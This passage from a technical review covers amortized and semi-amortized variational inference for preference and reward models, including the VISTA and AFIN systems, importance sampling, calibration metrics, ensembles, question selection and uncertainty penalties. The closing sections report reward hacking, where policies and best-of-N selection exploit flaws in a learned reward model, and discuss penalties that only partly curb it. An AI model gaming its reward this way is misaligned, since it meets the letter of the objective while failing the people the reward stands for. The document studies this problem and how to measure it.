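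The ratio of about 30 also depends on how long the chain runs. Drawing more samples would take longer but describe the posterior better, whereas MAVRL's approximation gap would remain even with more training. The policies' returns don't show which posterior was more accurate, because the policies were trained on a single estimate of the reward and did not use the posterior's spread.

### A short optimization from the network's estimate

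Semi-amortized inference combines the two approaches. Kim, Wiseman and colleagues introduced it in *Semi-Amortized Variational Autoencoders* (2018). As *A Review of Learning with Deep Generative Models* (2018) describes, the encoder provides initial values for the variational parameters, and an optimizer then refines them for each case.

For the judge who chose A once, the averaging encoder outputs a mean of 1.3 instead of 0.41. With the variance held at 0.5, four gradient steps on the ELBO with a step size of 0.5 move the mean to 0.77, 0.55, 0.46 and 0.43, removing most of the error. The rise in the ELBO is a lower bound on this judge's amortization gap, because the refined distribution is still in the same family.

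In this example, any reasonable starting point leads to the same answer. Starting from the prior would have been faster for this judge, because the prior's mean of 0 is closer to 0.41 than 1.3 is. The starting point matters more with a neural decoder, where the ELBO may have several local maxima.

The language-model system *VISTA* (October 2026) uses refinement to infer a person's values from survey answers. Its encoder outputs a Gaussian with 32 components. Refinement leaves the variances alone and takes 100 gradient steps on the mean, minimizing

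$$\mathcal L_{\text{choice}}(D_u; \mu) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert \mu - \mu_0 \rVert^2,$$

where $\mu_0$ is the encoder's estimate and the first term is the error in predicting the person's observed answers. Training alternates between refining the users' means and updating the decoder to work with the refined means.

This objective differs from the ELBO and can count the same evidence twice. The encoder has already used the answers to compute $\mu_0$, and refinement then fits them again. Suppose an encoder outputs the correct mean of 0.41 after one choice of A. If $\lambda$ is 1.2, which matches the posterior's variance of 0.83, refinement moves the estimate to 0.69, close to the exact posterior mean of 0.70 after two choices of A. Refinement on the ELBO would have left the estimate at 0.41. *VISTA*'s decoder may learn to compensate, since it trains on refined means, but the variances do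 not change to reflect the extra fitting.

The paper reports the percentage of held-out answers that the whole value model predicts correctly. The table shows this percentage first with the person's own profile and then with somebody else's. The last column shows the difference between these two percentages for PAL. Food2D has simulated users, the World Values Survey respondents are from the United States and Britain, and the PrimeX row uses 18 answers about people's general view of the world.

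| Dataset | Own profile | Another person's profile | Difference | PAL's difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Food2D | 62.5 | 51.1 | 11.4 | 9.3 |
| World Values Survey | 78.9 | 70.2 | 8.7 | 6.6 |
| PrimeX | 63.2 | 61.2 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

The model clearly learns something about individuals, but no experiment compares its results with and without the 100 refinement steps, so the gain from refinement alone is unknown. Its lead over PAL on two datasets could come from the encoder, the decoder or Kim and Kim's mirrored-means loss, which *VISTA* also uses. Scoring the same users at $\mu_0$ and at the refined mean would measure the gain from refinement with little extra work.

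*VISTA* uses the plain encoder when speed matters. It chooses survey questions one at a time and updates the posterior with a single forward pass after each answer. On the World Values Survey, it stopped after an average of 8.1 questions out of 131 and kept about 94% of the gain from a person's full set of answers.

### One network for many statistical models

Most encoders have to be retrained when the prior or the likelihood changes. Ko and Domke (2026), in *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference*, train one network, AFIN, that takes as input a description of the model, which gives the type and parameters of the prior and of each observation's likelihood. The network embeds each item, exchanges information between the embeddings through attention, sums them, and outputs a Gaussian that can include correlations.

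The network trains on simulated data, so it needs no human data. For each training example, a program draws a model, then a latent value $z$ from the model's prior, then observations $y$ from its likelihoods. In the two-answer example, the program would draw a reward difference and simulate a judge's choice. The network learns to maximize the average of $\log q(z)$ rather than the ELBO, where $\log q(z)$ is the log density it gives to the $z$ that generated the observations. The best Gaussian for this objective has exactly the posterior's mean and variance, which are 0.41 and 0.83 after one choice of A. The objective penalizes missing any region where the posterior has probability, whereas the ELBO tends to favour narrower distributions.

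Training AFIN took just under 24 hours on one GPU, and a forward pass takes about 15 milliseconds. In tests on models somewhat larger than those in training, fitting a Gaussian to each model separately took 27 to 100 seconds, and an MCMC sampler took 95 to 308 seconds. By the formula above, the time saved makes up for the training time after about 280 to 3,200 models, if AFIN's answer is accurate enough.

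Nobody has to accept that answer as it stands. Ko and Domke correct it with importance sampling, which works as follows:

1. Draw many values $z_s$ from the network's Gaussian $q$.
2. Give each one the weight $w_s = p(z_s)\,p(y \mid z_s)/q(z_s)$.
3. Divide the weights by their sum, and use them to compute averages.

The method gives large weights to values that the network proposes too rarely. With enough draws, the weighted averages approach those of the exact posterior and reflect any skew that a Gaussian cannot represent. The method can therefore correct both gaps, whereas refinement within the Gaussian family can only reduce the amortization gap. On 12 real datasets, AFIN with up to 500 million draws had a lower error than every rival at its largest budget, and took about 2 to 10 seconds per dataset.

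Importance sampling works badly when the proposal misses part of the posterior. Suppose the network outputs $\mathcal N(1, 0.25)$ for the judge who chose A once. The exact posterior has 6% of its probability below −1, but only about one draw in 30,000 falls there. A draw at 1 gets a weight of 0.22 and a draw at −1 gets about 243, so a few rare draws determine the result.

The weights can reveal this problem. Ko and Domke report the effective sample size, which is low when a few draws carry most of the weight. It was 95% of the number of draws for models with 256 observations and 4 latent dimensions, but 47% for models with one observation and 16 dimensions. A second diagnostic measures how heavy the upper tail of the weights is. It exceeded its usual warning level of 0.7 in a quarter of the tasks with one observation and 16 dimensions, and about twice as often when Gaussians were fitted separately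 to each task. The estimate can still be wrong when both diagnostics are good, since the draws may have missed a region entirely.

Ko and Domke do not test AFIN on preferences, but one of its likelihoods, logistic regression, covers a common case. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, as in Bayesian REX, the Bradley–Terry model is a logistic regression on the difference between two options' features. However, AFIN was trained on at most 16 latent dimensions, and Bayesian REX has 64 weights. Adding a new kind of likelihood to AFIN takes less compute than training a new network. Training a small adapter for counts took about five GPU-hours and left the rest of AFIN unchanged.

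Importance weighting would be harder for user encoders with many latent components. If each of the 1,024 components in Kim and Kim's models independently reduced the effective sample size by 1%, only 0.003% of it would remain. Many of these models also use tiny KL weights, so it is unclear which posterior importance weighting should approximate.

### Cases unlike the training data

AFIN's errors grow outside its training range. Within that range, nominal 90% intervals contained the true value 87.5% of the time. Coverage fell to 74% for models with 24 to 64 dimensions and to 57% for datasets with 384 to 1,024 observations, although it was still 91% on a separate set with 320 to 400 observations. Correction by importance sampling was least reliable for the higher-dimensional models, where it reduced the average error in the mean from 0.134 to 0.068 but increased the error in the covariance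 from 0.234 to 0.323.

A rare user can have the same problem even without any change in the population. *Meta-Amortized Variational Inference and Learning* (2019) writes the amortized objective as an average over all cases, so a case that seldom occurs has little influence on the encoder. If 99% of judges chose A ten times and only 1% chose once, the averaging encoder outputs nearly the right answer for the majority. The amortization gap for the rare judges doubles from 0.53 to about 1.1, but the average gap over all judges is only about 0.01, so the average ELBO can be good even when the posterior for a minority is bad.

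Millidge and colleagues suggest, for policies, running the extra optimization only where the shared network's estimate is known to be poor. For a user encoder, the first few refinement steps could serve as the test, since a large rise in the ELBO means the encoder's estimate for that person was poor. *VISTA* proposes another signal, how well a person's answers fit the patterns learned from the population, and suggests asking more questions of people whose answers fit badly.

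Refinement can correct an inaccurate estimate of a user's preferences, but it cannot capture preferences outside what the decoder can represent. It also cannot improve a reward encoder's output for an unfamiliar answer, because there is no feedback on that answer and therefore no likelihood to refine on. The only remedy is to collect feedback and train again.

### Refinement when choices are few

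Separate fits overfit most easily for users with short histories. Refinement on a true ELBO is fairly safe because the prior limits how far one choice can move the estimate, but many reward models give the prior almost no weight. With a KL weight of 0.001, the value used in VRF, the best Gaussian after a single choice of A has a mean of about 5.3. It gives more than 99% probability to the same choice being made again, compared with 59% under the exact posterior.

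An encoder trained with the same weight can avoid this mistake. In VPL, VRF and *VISTA*, the encoder is trained to produce a profile that predicts the person's other choices, so it learns from thousands of people how far a short history should move the profile. Refinement uses only the choices the person has already made. *VISTA*'s penalty for moving away from $\mu_0$ preserves some of what the encoder learned. Without the penalty, 32 free components could probably fit all 18 PrimeX answers even if those answers revealed nothing about the person.

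The evidence on short histories mostly favours the shared network. On PRISM, VRF's lead over PAL was largest, at 1.9 points, when new users had one comparison. PReF fits each user's weights separately. On PersonalLLM's most diverse users, its accuracy fell from 94.4% for training users with 45 comparisons to 81.1% for new users with nine, while VRF's fell only from 95.6% to 95.1%. But PAL also fits new users by optimization, and its accuracy did not fall (88.8% and 89.3%), so separate fitting does not necessarily cause overfitting. These systems also differ in their decoders and training, so the comparison is indirect.

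An encoder may also make the opposite error and pull everyone towards the average. *VISTA* compares its profiles with PAL's by passing both to a language model and scoring the model's answers separately for majority and minority views. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a profile of the average person.

| Dataset and system | Answers where the person holds a minority view | Answers where the person agrees with the majority |
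| --- | --- | --- |
| World Values Survey, *VISTA* | +6.4 | −0.3 |
| World Values Survey, PAL | +9.4 | −1.5 |
| PrimeX, *VISTA* | +11.2 | −3.7 |
| PrimeX, PAL | +13.0 | −6.6 |

PAL moved further from the average on both datasets, which helped more with minority views but did more harm elsewhere. *VISTA*'s net gain was larger on both, but only by 0.1 points on the World Values Survey. Even with a personal profile, *VISTA* got only 41% of the minority answers right on the World Values Survey and 24% on PrimeX.

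## Whether the reported uncertainty can be trusted, and what it is used for

An encoder outputs a variance with each mean, but most experiments so far have scored only the mean. The variance matters when a system uses it to decide what to ask a person next or which answers to avoid. For either purpose, it has to measure the right kind of uncertainty and be roughly the right size.

### Which uncertainty a predicted variance measures

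More data would remove epistemic uncertainty, while aleatoric uncertainty would remain. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares uncertainty methods for language-model reward models, gives the standard way to separate the two. Let $Y$ be 1 if a judge picks A over B and 0 otherwise, and let $p = \sigma(d)$ be the chance of picking A at reward difference $d$. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}[Y] = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_d[p]}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb E_d[p(1-p)]}_{\text{aleatoric}}.$$

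Two models can make the same prediction for opposite reasons:

| What the model has inferred | Chance of A | Epistemic part | Aleatoric part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $d$ is exactly 0 | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| $d$ is 4 or −4, equally likely | 50% | 0.23 | 0.02 |

The judge has no preference when $d = 0$, so no amount of data will improve the prediction, but a single choice is almost enough to show which option the judge prefers when $d = \pm 4$.

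When a network outputs a mean and a variance for each reward, the variance can represent epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty. *RewardUQ* treats an answer's reward as a fixed number, so the Bradley–Terry model accounts for all the randomness in choices and any variance in the reward is epistemic. Other methods, such as distributional preference learning, treat the reward as a new random draw at each judgment, so its variance is aleatoric. The kind of uncertainty depends on the training objective, and some objectives produce neither kind. For example, the variance that optimizes AVRIL's objective doesn't depend on the number of visits.

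### Why a loss on choices does not teach a network what it doesn't know

Suppose a network outputs a distribution over $p$ and is then trained on one observed choice. If the loss is the average of $-\log p$ over that distribution, Jensen's inequality implies that a single point never has a higher loss than a spread with the same mean, so training removes the spread. If the loss uses only the mean of $p$, the spread has no effect on it, and the two rows of the table are indistinguishable.

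*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) proves that losses of this kind favour reporting more or less confidence than the evidence warrants, and that the reported uncertainty doesn't fall as the sample grows. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) concludes that no meaningful loss seems to favour reporting uncertainty faithfully.

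A penalty can keep the distribution wide, but then the penalty determines the width. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) reports experiments at several sample sizes in which the epistemic uncertainty was arbitrary and depended closely on the penalty's weight $\lambda$. In reward modelling, the ICRM's Beta distribution has the same problem, since its best concentration depends only on $\lambda$ and the number of examples.

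An ELBO avoids this problem if it counts each term as often as Bayes' rule does. The prior and the likelihood then determine the width, which shrinks as feedback accumulates. With a KL weight of 0.001, or a KL term for every comparison, the modeller again largely chooses the width.

### Posteriors that are too narrow or miss a peak

A correctly weighted ELBO can still understate uncertainty. Maximizing it minimizes the KL divergence from $q$ to the posterior $p$, which is an average over draws from $q$. The divergence is large if $q$ puts probability where the posterior has almost none, but a $q$ that is too narrow receives little penalty for leaving out a region where the posterior has plenty, because few draws land there.

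The opposite divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, averages over the posterior and penalizes $q$ for leaving out regions where the posterior has mass. The table lists it alongside the earlier figures for A and B after four comparisons, where $q$ is a pair of independent Gaussians.

| | Standard deviation of $r_A$ | Standard deviation of $r_A - r_B$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact posterior | 0.84 | 0.89 |
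| Best fit by $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p)$, as in the ELBO | 0.76 | 1.07 |
| Best fit by $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)$ | 0.84 | 1.18 |

The opposite divergence gets the variance of each reward right, as *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* (2023) proves for Gaussian posteriors, but it does worse on the difference between rewards, which decides between A and B. *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* (Margossian and Pillaud-Vivien, 2024) proves that when the exact posterior has dependent components, an independent approximation can match at most one of the variances, the precisions, and the generalized variance (a measure of the posterior's overall volume), whichever divergence is used.

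If the true posterior is Gaussian and the fitted Gaussian leaves out correlations, maximizing the ELBO matches the diagonal of the true precision matrix. For two rewards with correlation $\rho$, the fitted variance of each is $1-\rho^2$ times the true variance, which is 19% of it at a correlation of 0.9 and 2% at 0.99. Long series of comparisons between the same options produce correlations like these. A family that includes correlations would avoid this shrinkage, which may partly explain why QVIRL's joint Gaussian had much better coverage than AVRIL.

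The same bias toward narrow fits can make $q$ miss a whole peak. Suppose an assistant has inferred that a user feels strongly about the level of detail, but not in which direction. The posterior over the reward difference has two equal peaks at 3 and −3, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. A Gaussian on one peak has a divergence of $\ln 2 = 0.69$ from this posterior, while the best Gaussian centred between the peaks has a divergence of 5.1. The fitted $q$ therefore covers only one peak and predicts the user's next choice with about 95% confidence, although the posterior gives 50%.

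The posterior has only one peak if the data are all comparisons, the reward is linear in its unknown weights, and the prior is Gaussian, because the log posterior is then concave. Demonstrations can produce several peaks, as in Ramachandran and Amir's example, where a high reward at any one of three states explains the expert's behavior. The posterior can also have several peaks when a user vector passes through a neural decoder.

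### Errors that accumulate along a trajectory

Policies depend on total rewards, and the uncertainty of a total depends on whether the errors at different steps are related. If each of $T$ steps has standard deviation $s$ and every pair of steps has correlation $\rho$, the total has variance

$$T s^2\,\big[1 + (T-1)\rho\big].$$

For 100 steps with a standard deviation of 0.1 each:

| Correlation between steps | Standard deviation of the total |
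| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 10 |

Even a weak correlation more than triples the uncertainty. Baur and colleagues' published algorithm for MAVRL draws separate noise for every transition, so it corresponds to the top row. If a trajectory passes through the same square ten times, the program draws ten different rewards for it, although a single reward function would give the square one value. Bayesian REX samples the weights of the reward function instead, so an error in one weight recurs in every frame. This is why its samples differed so widely on the policy that did nothing until the game timed out.

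Ignoring correlation can also overstate uncertainty. If the only unknown is an offset common to all steps, the difference in total reward between two 100-step trajectories is known exactly, but assuming independent errors would give it a standard deviation of 1.4.

Language-model rewards have the same problem when a system compares two answers. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) fit a linear reward on a language model's features and compute confidence intervals using large-sample theory, not variational inference. For the difference between two answers' rewards, they add the two variances because the answers come from different language models. But the same estimated weights score both answers, so the errors are generally correlated. In one of their examples, two film reviews have rewards of 0.494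 and 0.472, and the interval for the difference runs from −1.14 to 1.18. If the reviews have similar features, most of the error cancels and the correct interval is much narrower.

### A confident posterior from a wrong model of choice

These errors all concern the approximation, but an exact posterior can also be wrong if people don't choose as the likelihood assumes. In the earlier example where 60% of users prefer detailed answers and 40% concise ones, a single Bradley–Terry reward converges on a difference of 0.31 between the two. After 10,000 comparisons, its posterior has a standard deviation of 0.02 and a 95% interval of 0.27 to 0.35, although every user's true difference is either 2 or −2.

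Misjudging a demonstrator's reliability has a similar effect. The corrupted demonstrations that badly degraded MAVRL came from a demonstrator with $\beta = 0.1$, while the model assumed $\beta = 10$.

Liu and colleagues estimate reliability instead of assuming it, using a model that multiplies each reward difference by a factor that depends on the annotator's characteristics. They fit the model to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM and found, for example, that annotators who were somewhat familiar with language models judged more reliably than the baseline group. Estimating the factor adds to the variance of the reward, as it should. In simulations with 200 to 600 comparisons, their 95% intervals contained the true reward 92% to 95% of the time.

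However, the simulated judges behaved as the model assumes, so this coverage does not test those assumptions. One is that everyone shares the same reward. If the 40% minority in the example had recognizable characteristics, the model could fit their choices with a negative reliability, which Liu and colleagues interpret as non-expert or even adversarial judgment. The minority's choices would then count as further evidence for the majority's preferences.

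### Calibration, and the results for VRF

Researchers usually can't check a posterior over rewards directly, because nobody knows the true reward. They check predicted choices instead. A model is calibrated if, among the pairs where it gives answer A a 70% chance, people pick A 70% of the time. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $n$ predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by predicted probability and averages the discrepancies:

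$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\,\text{observed frequency in } B_m - \text{average prediction in } B_m\,\big|.$$

If half the predictions are 90% and come true 80% of the time, and the other half are 60% and come true 60% of the time, the ECE is $0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.05$.

Lee and colleagues compared VRF with an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, using ten bins and five runs. Lower values are better in every column, and the last two columns give the average negative log-likelihood, which also penalizes uninformative predictions.

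| Dataset | ECE, Bradley–Terry | ECE, VRF | Log loss, Bradley–Terry | Log loss, VRF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PersonalLLM, very diverse users | 0.016 | 0.010 | 0.258 | 0.175 |
| PRISM | 0.084 | 0.027 | 0.686 | 0.635 |
| TL;DR, 100 comparisons per user | 0.135 | 0.076 | 0.757 | 0.686 |
| TL;DR, 150 comparisons per user | 0.116 | 0.122 | 0.728 | 0.720 |

VRF is better calibrated than the baseline in three of the four settings. In the fourth, TL;DR with 150 comparisons, its ECE is slightly higher, but the difference is much smaller than the standard deviation across the baseline's runs (0.036). Both models are badly overconfident there, and predicting 50% for every pair would give a lower log loss (0.693) than either.

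The improvement on PRISM is large, but its cause is unclear. VRF moves a prediction towards 50% when its basis rewards disagree about a pair. Dividing all of the Bradley–Terry model's rewards by one constant, fitted on held-out choices, would also make its predictions less extreme, so VRF should be expected to outperform this simple correction.

The result also doesn't validate the variance $\sigma_u^2$ that VRF's encoder outputs for each user, which affects the correction only through the user's weights. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues sorted new PRISM users into three groups by $\sigma_u$, and VRF outperformed the competing methods in every group. Testing $\sigma_u$ would instead require checking whether VRF's own accuracy falls from the most certain group to the least certain.

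### Why calibrated choices do not establish a correct posterior

The confident posterior around 0.31 is perfectly calibrated, because the detailed answer wins 57.6% of comparisons by randomly chosen users, as the posterior predicts. Calibration on choices tests the average prediction, and many different posteriors have the same average.

The two models in the first table of this section are another example. Both predict 50%, but they make different predictions about whether a second choice by the same judge will match the first. The two choices agree half the time if $d$ is 0 and 96% of the time if $d$ is 4 or −4. ECE scores each choice separately, so it gives both models the same score. Scoring predictions for several choices by one person together would distinguish them, and user datasets already contain the data needed to do this.

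Even on single choices, a low ECE can be uninformative. A model that predicts 50% for every pair, with the answers in random order, has an ECE near zero, but its predictions give no information about which answer people prefer. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of uncertainty in language models, describes a related problem in reasoning tasks, where methods with good overall calibration often fail to separate right from wrong answers to the same question. A system needs to make that distinction when it picks the best of several answers.

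Calibration tests also usually use the same kinds of answers as the training data. A policy that optimizes a reward moves away from those answers, and a good ECE on familiar pairs is little evidence that the variance is reliable on the new ones. Tests that directly check a posterior over rewards use simulations with a known reward, like the grid worlds where AVRIL was found to be overconfident.

### Ensembles, the Laplace approximation and Bayesian last layers

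Most uncertainty-aware reward models for language models don't use amortized variational inference. The most common method is to train an ensemble of reward models from different random starts and use the spread of their scores as the uncertainty estimate. To save computation, the ensemble members can share one frozen language model and differ only in a small network on top or in a low-rank adapter, which is a small set of extra weights that modifies the language model's layers.

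The Laplace approximation trains one model to find the peak of the posterior over its weights, then fits a Gaussian there with the inverse of the curvature as its covariance. For a judge who chose A once, the peak is at $d = 0.40$ and the curvature is 1.24, which gives a variance of 0.81, close to the exact posterior's 0.83. A full language model has too many weights for this, so researchers apply it only to the adapter weights or to the final linear layer, a method called a Bayesian last layer. Because all answers share these weights, the Gaussian includes the correlations between their rewards.

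*RewardUQ* tested four methods: an ensemble of small networks, an ensemble of adapters, a Bayesian last layer, and dropout, which scores the answer repeatedly, each time switching off random parts of the network. It included no amortized variational method. The models had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and were trained on three preference datasets with 62,000 to 273,000 pairs, then evaluated on RewardBench.

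Each method gives every answer an interval, and a prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two answers being compared don't overlap. The ranking score rises with confident correct predictions and falls with confident wrong ones. In the simplest form of the score, a model that is confident in 40% of its correct predictions and 20% of its wrong ones scores 0.2.

The Bayesian last layer scored highest in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of small networks when the training data was UltraFeedback. The language model's size and earlier training mattered more than the method. The two methods that use frozen features did much better when the language model had already been tuned as a reward model. With a general-purpose model, they did worse than the adapter ensemble and dropout, which also train the language model. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the paper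 attributes to overconfidence.

Some details of the comparison affect how well these scores reflect the quality of a posterior. The test for overlapping intervals ignores correlation between the two rewards. The Bayesian last layer omits a factor of at most ¼ from the curvature to reduce the computation needed for updates. In the one-choice example, this would lower the variance from 0.81 to 0.5, although the multiplier that turns standard deviations into intervals can partly compensate. Ensembles can overstate uncertainty because members appear to disagree even when their rewards differ only by a constant, so *RewardUQ* adds a training term that centres every member's rewards on zero.

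The intervals have low calibration error, below 0.01 for the two model sizes examined in detail. But this measure penalizes only intervals that fail to reach the observed frequency, so a method could score perfectly by making every interval very wide.

### Choosing what to ask

A good question is one whose answer the model can't predict but would learn from. Information gain measures this as the entropy of the predicted answer minus the entropy that would remain if the reward were known:

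$$I(y; z) = H\big(\mathbb E_z[p]\big) - \mathbb E_z\big[H(p)\big],$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of a choice with probability $p$. When $d$ is exactly 0, the gain is 0 bits. When $d$ is 4 or −4, it is 0.87 bits. A system that simply asked about pairs with predictions near 50% could waste its questions on pairs to which the user is indifferent.

Poddar and colleagues use information gain to choose questions for a new VPL user:

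1. Draw many candidate sets of questions from the preference dataset.
2. For each set, use the encoder's Gaussians over $z$ to estimate how much the answers would reveal about $z$.
3. Put the best set to the user.
4. Encode the real answers and run the policy with the resulting $z$.

To reduce the computation in step 2, they assume that all patterns of answers are equally likely. This can make a poor question look good. If every user prefers a clean kitchen to a dirty one, the answer provides no information, but the calculation gives half the weight to a user who prefers it dirty, and the encoder may well output a different Gaussian for that user.

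In the simulated robotics experiments, the chosen questions produced better policies at every number of questions tested, and matched the usual performance with half as many questions. The users were also simulated, and Poddar and colleagues mention applying the method to language models only as a possible extension. The method relies on the width of the Gaussian, so using it with language models would require a larger KL weight than in their language experiments, one of which set the weight to zero.

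A poor posterior can lead to poor choices of questions, as it did for AVRIL in Bajgar and colleagues' grid worlds. Using MAVRL involves choosing types of feedback as well as questions, and its maps of reward variance suggest where each type would help. Baur and colleagues did not use the variance to choose feedback, but they list doing so as future work.

### Penalizing uncertain rewards

When a system chooses an answer instead of a question, uncertainty is a reason for caution. The usual rule subtracts a multiple $k$ of the standard deviation from the mean reward:

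$$\text{score}(a) = \mu(a) - k\,s(a).$$

If an answer's score is its mean reward minus $k$ standard deviations, then with $k = 1$ an answer with mean 2 and standard deviation 1.5 scores 0.5. It ranks below an answer with mean 1.6 and standard deviation 0.3, which scores 1.3. The penalty does not change the ranking if all candidates are equally uncertain.

Liu and colleagues tested this rule in best-of-$N$ selection. A language model wrote 128 answers to each of 805 prompts, their reward model chose among $N$ of them, and a larger reward model served as the gold standard. The last column shows results for a rule that ignores uncertainty and instead penalizes answers by their Wasserstein distance from what the language model typically writes.

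| Candidates $N$ | Highest reward | Highest lower bound | Highest reward with distance penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 | 387.2 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 | 358.8 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 | 359.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 | 352.9 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 | 342.5 |

The lower bound helped at every $N$, by 0.7% to 2.2%. Liu and colleagues also added it to three other selection rules, including the distance penalty, and it raised the gold score in 17 of the 20 comparisons overall. They don't report how much the results varied between runs, so some of these small differences may be noise.

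The uncertainty penalty did little against reward hacking. As the number of candidates rose from 40 to 128, the gold score fell by about 50 points with or without the penalty. The distance penalty raised scores far more. One likely reason the uncertainty penalty did so little is that its intervals account only for uncertainty in the last layer's weights and treat the features as fixed, so an answer can exploit a flaw in the features without having a wide interval.

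Caution can also rule out good policies. In Brown and colleagues' Atari experiments, ranking by the 5th percentile would have rejected a very good one for Breakout. A penalty on aleatoric variance, like Siththaranjan and colleagues' low-percentile ranking, avoids answers that people disagree about rather than those unfamiliar to the model.

Penalties can also be applied during training. *RewardUQ* cites many studies that lower or discard uncertain rewards during reinforcement learning, mostly with ensembles, but it does not test any of them. According to the subtitle of *Helping or Herding?*, ensembles used this way "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Ensemble members trained on the same dataset can make the same error, so their predictions can agree and still be wrong.

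The evidence is even thinner for amortized models. BNRM reduced some forms of reward hacking, but the experiments did not separate the effect of its posterior from that of its architecture. Duan and colleagues could provide the missing evidence by ranking the answers in their best-of-405 test by a low percentile of the posterior and comparing the resulting gold scores with those from ranking by the posterior mean.
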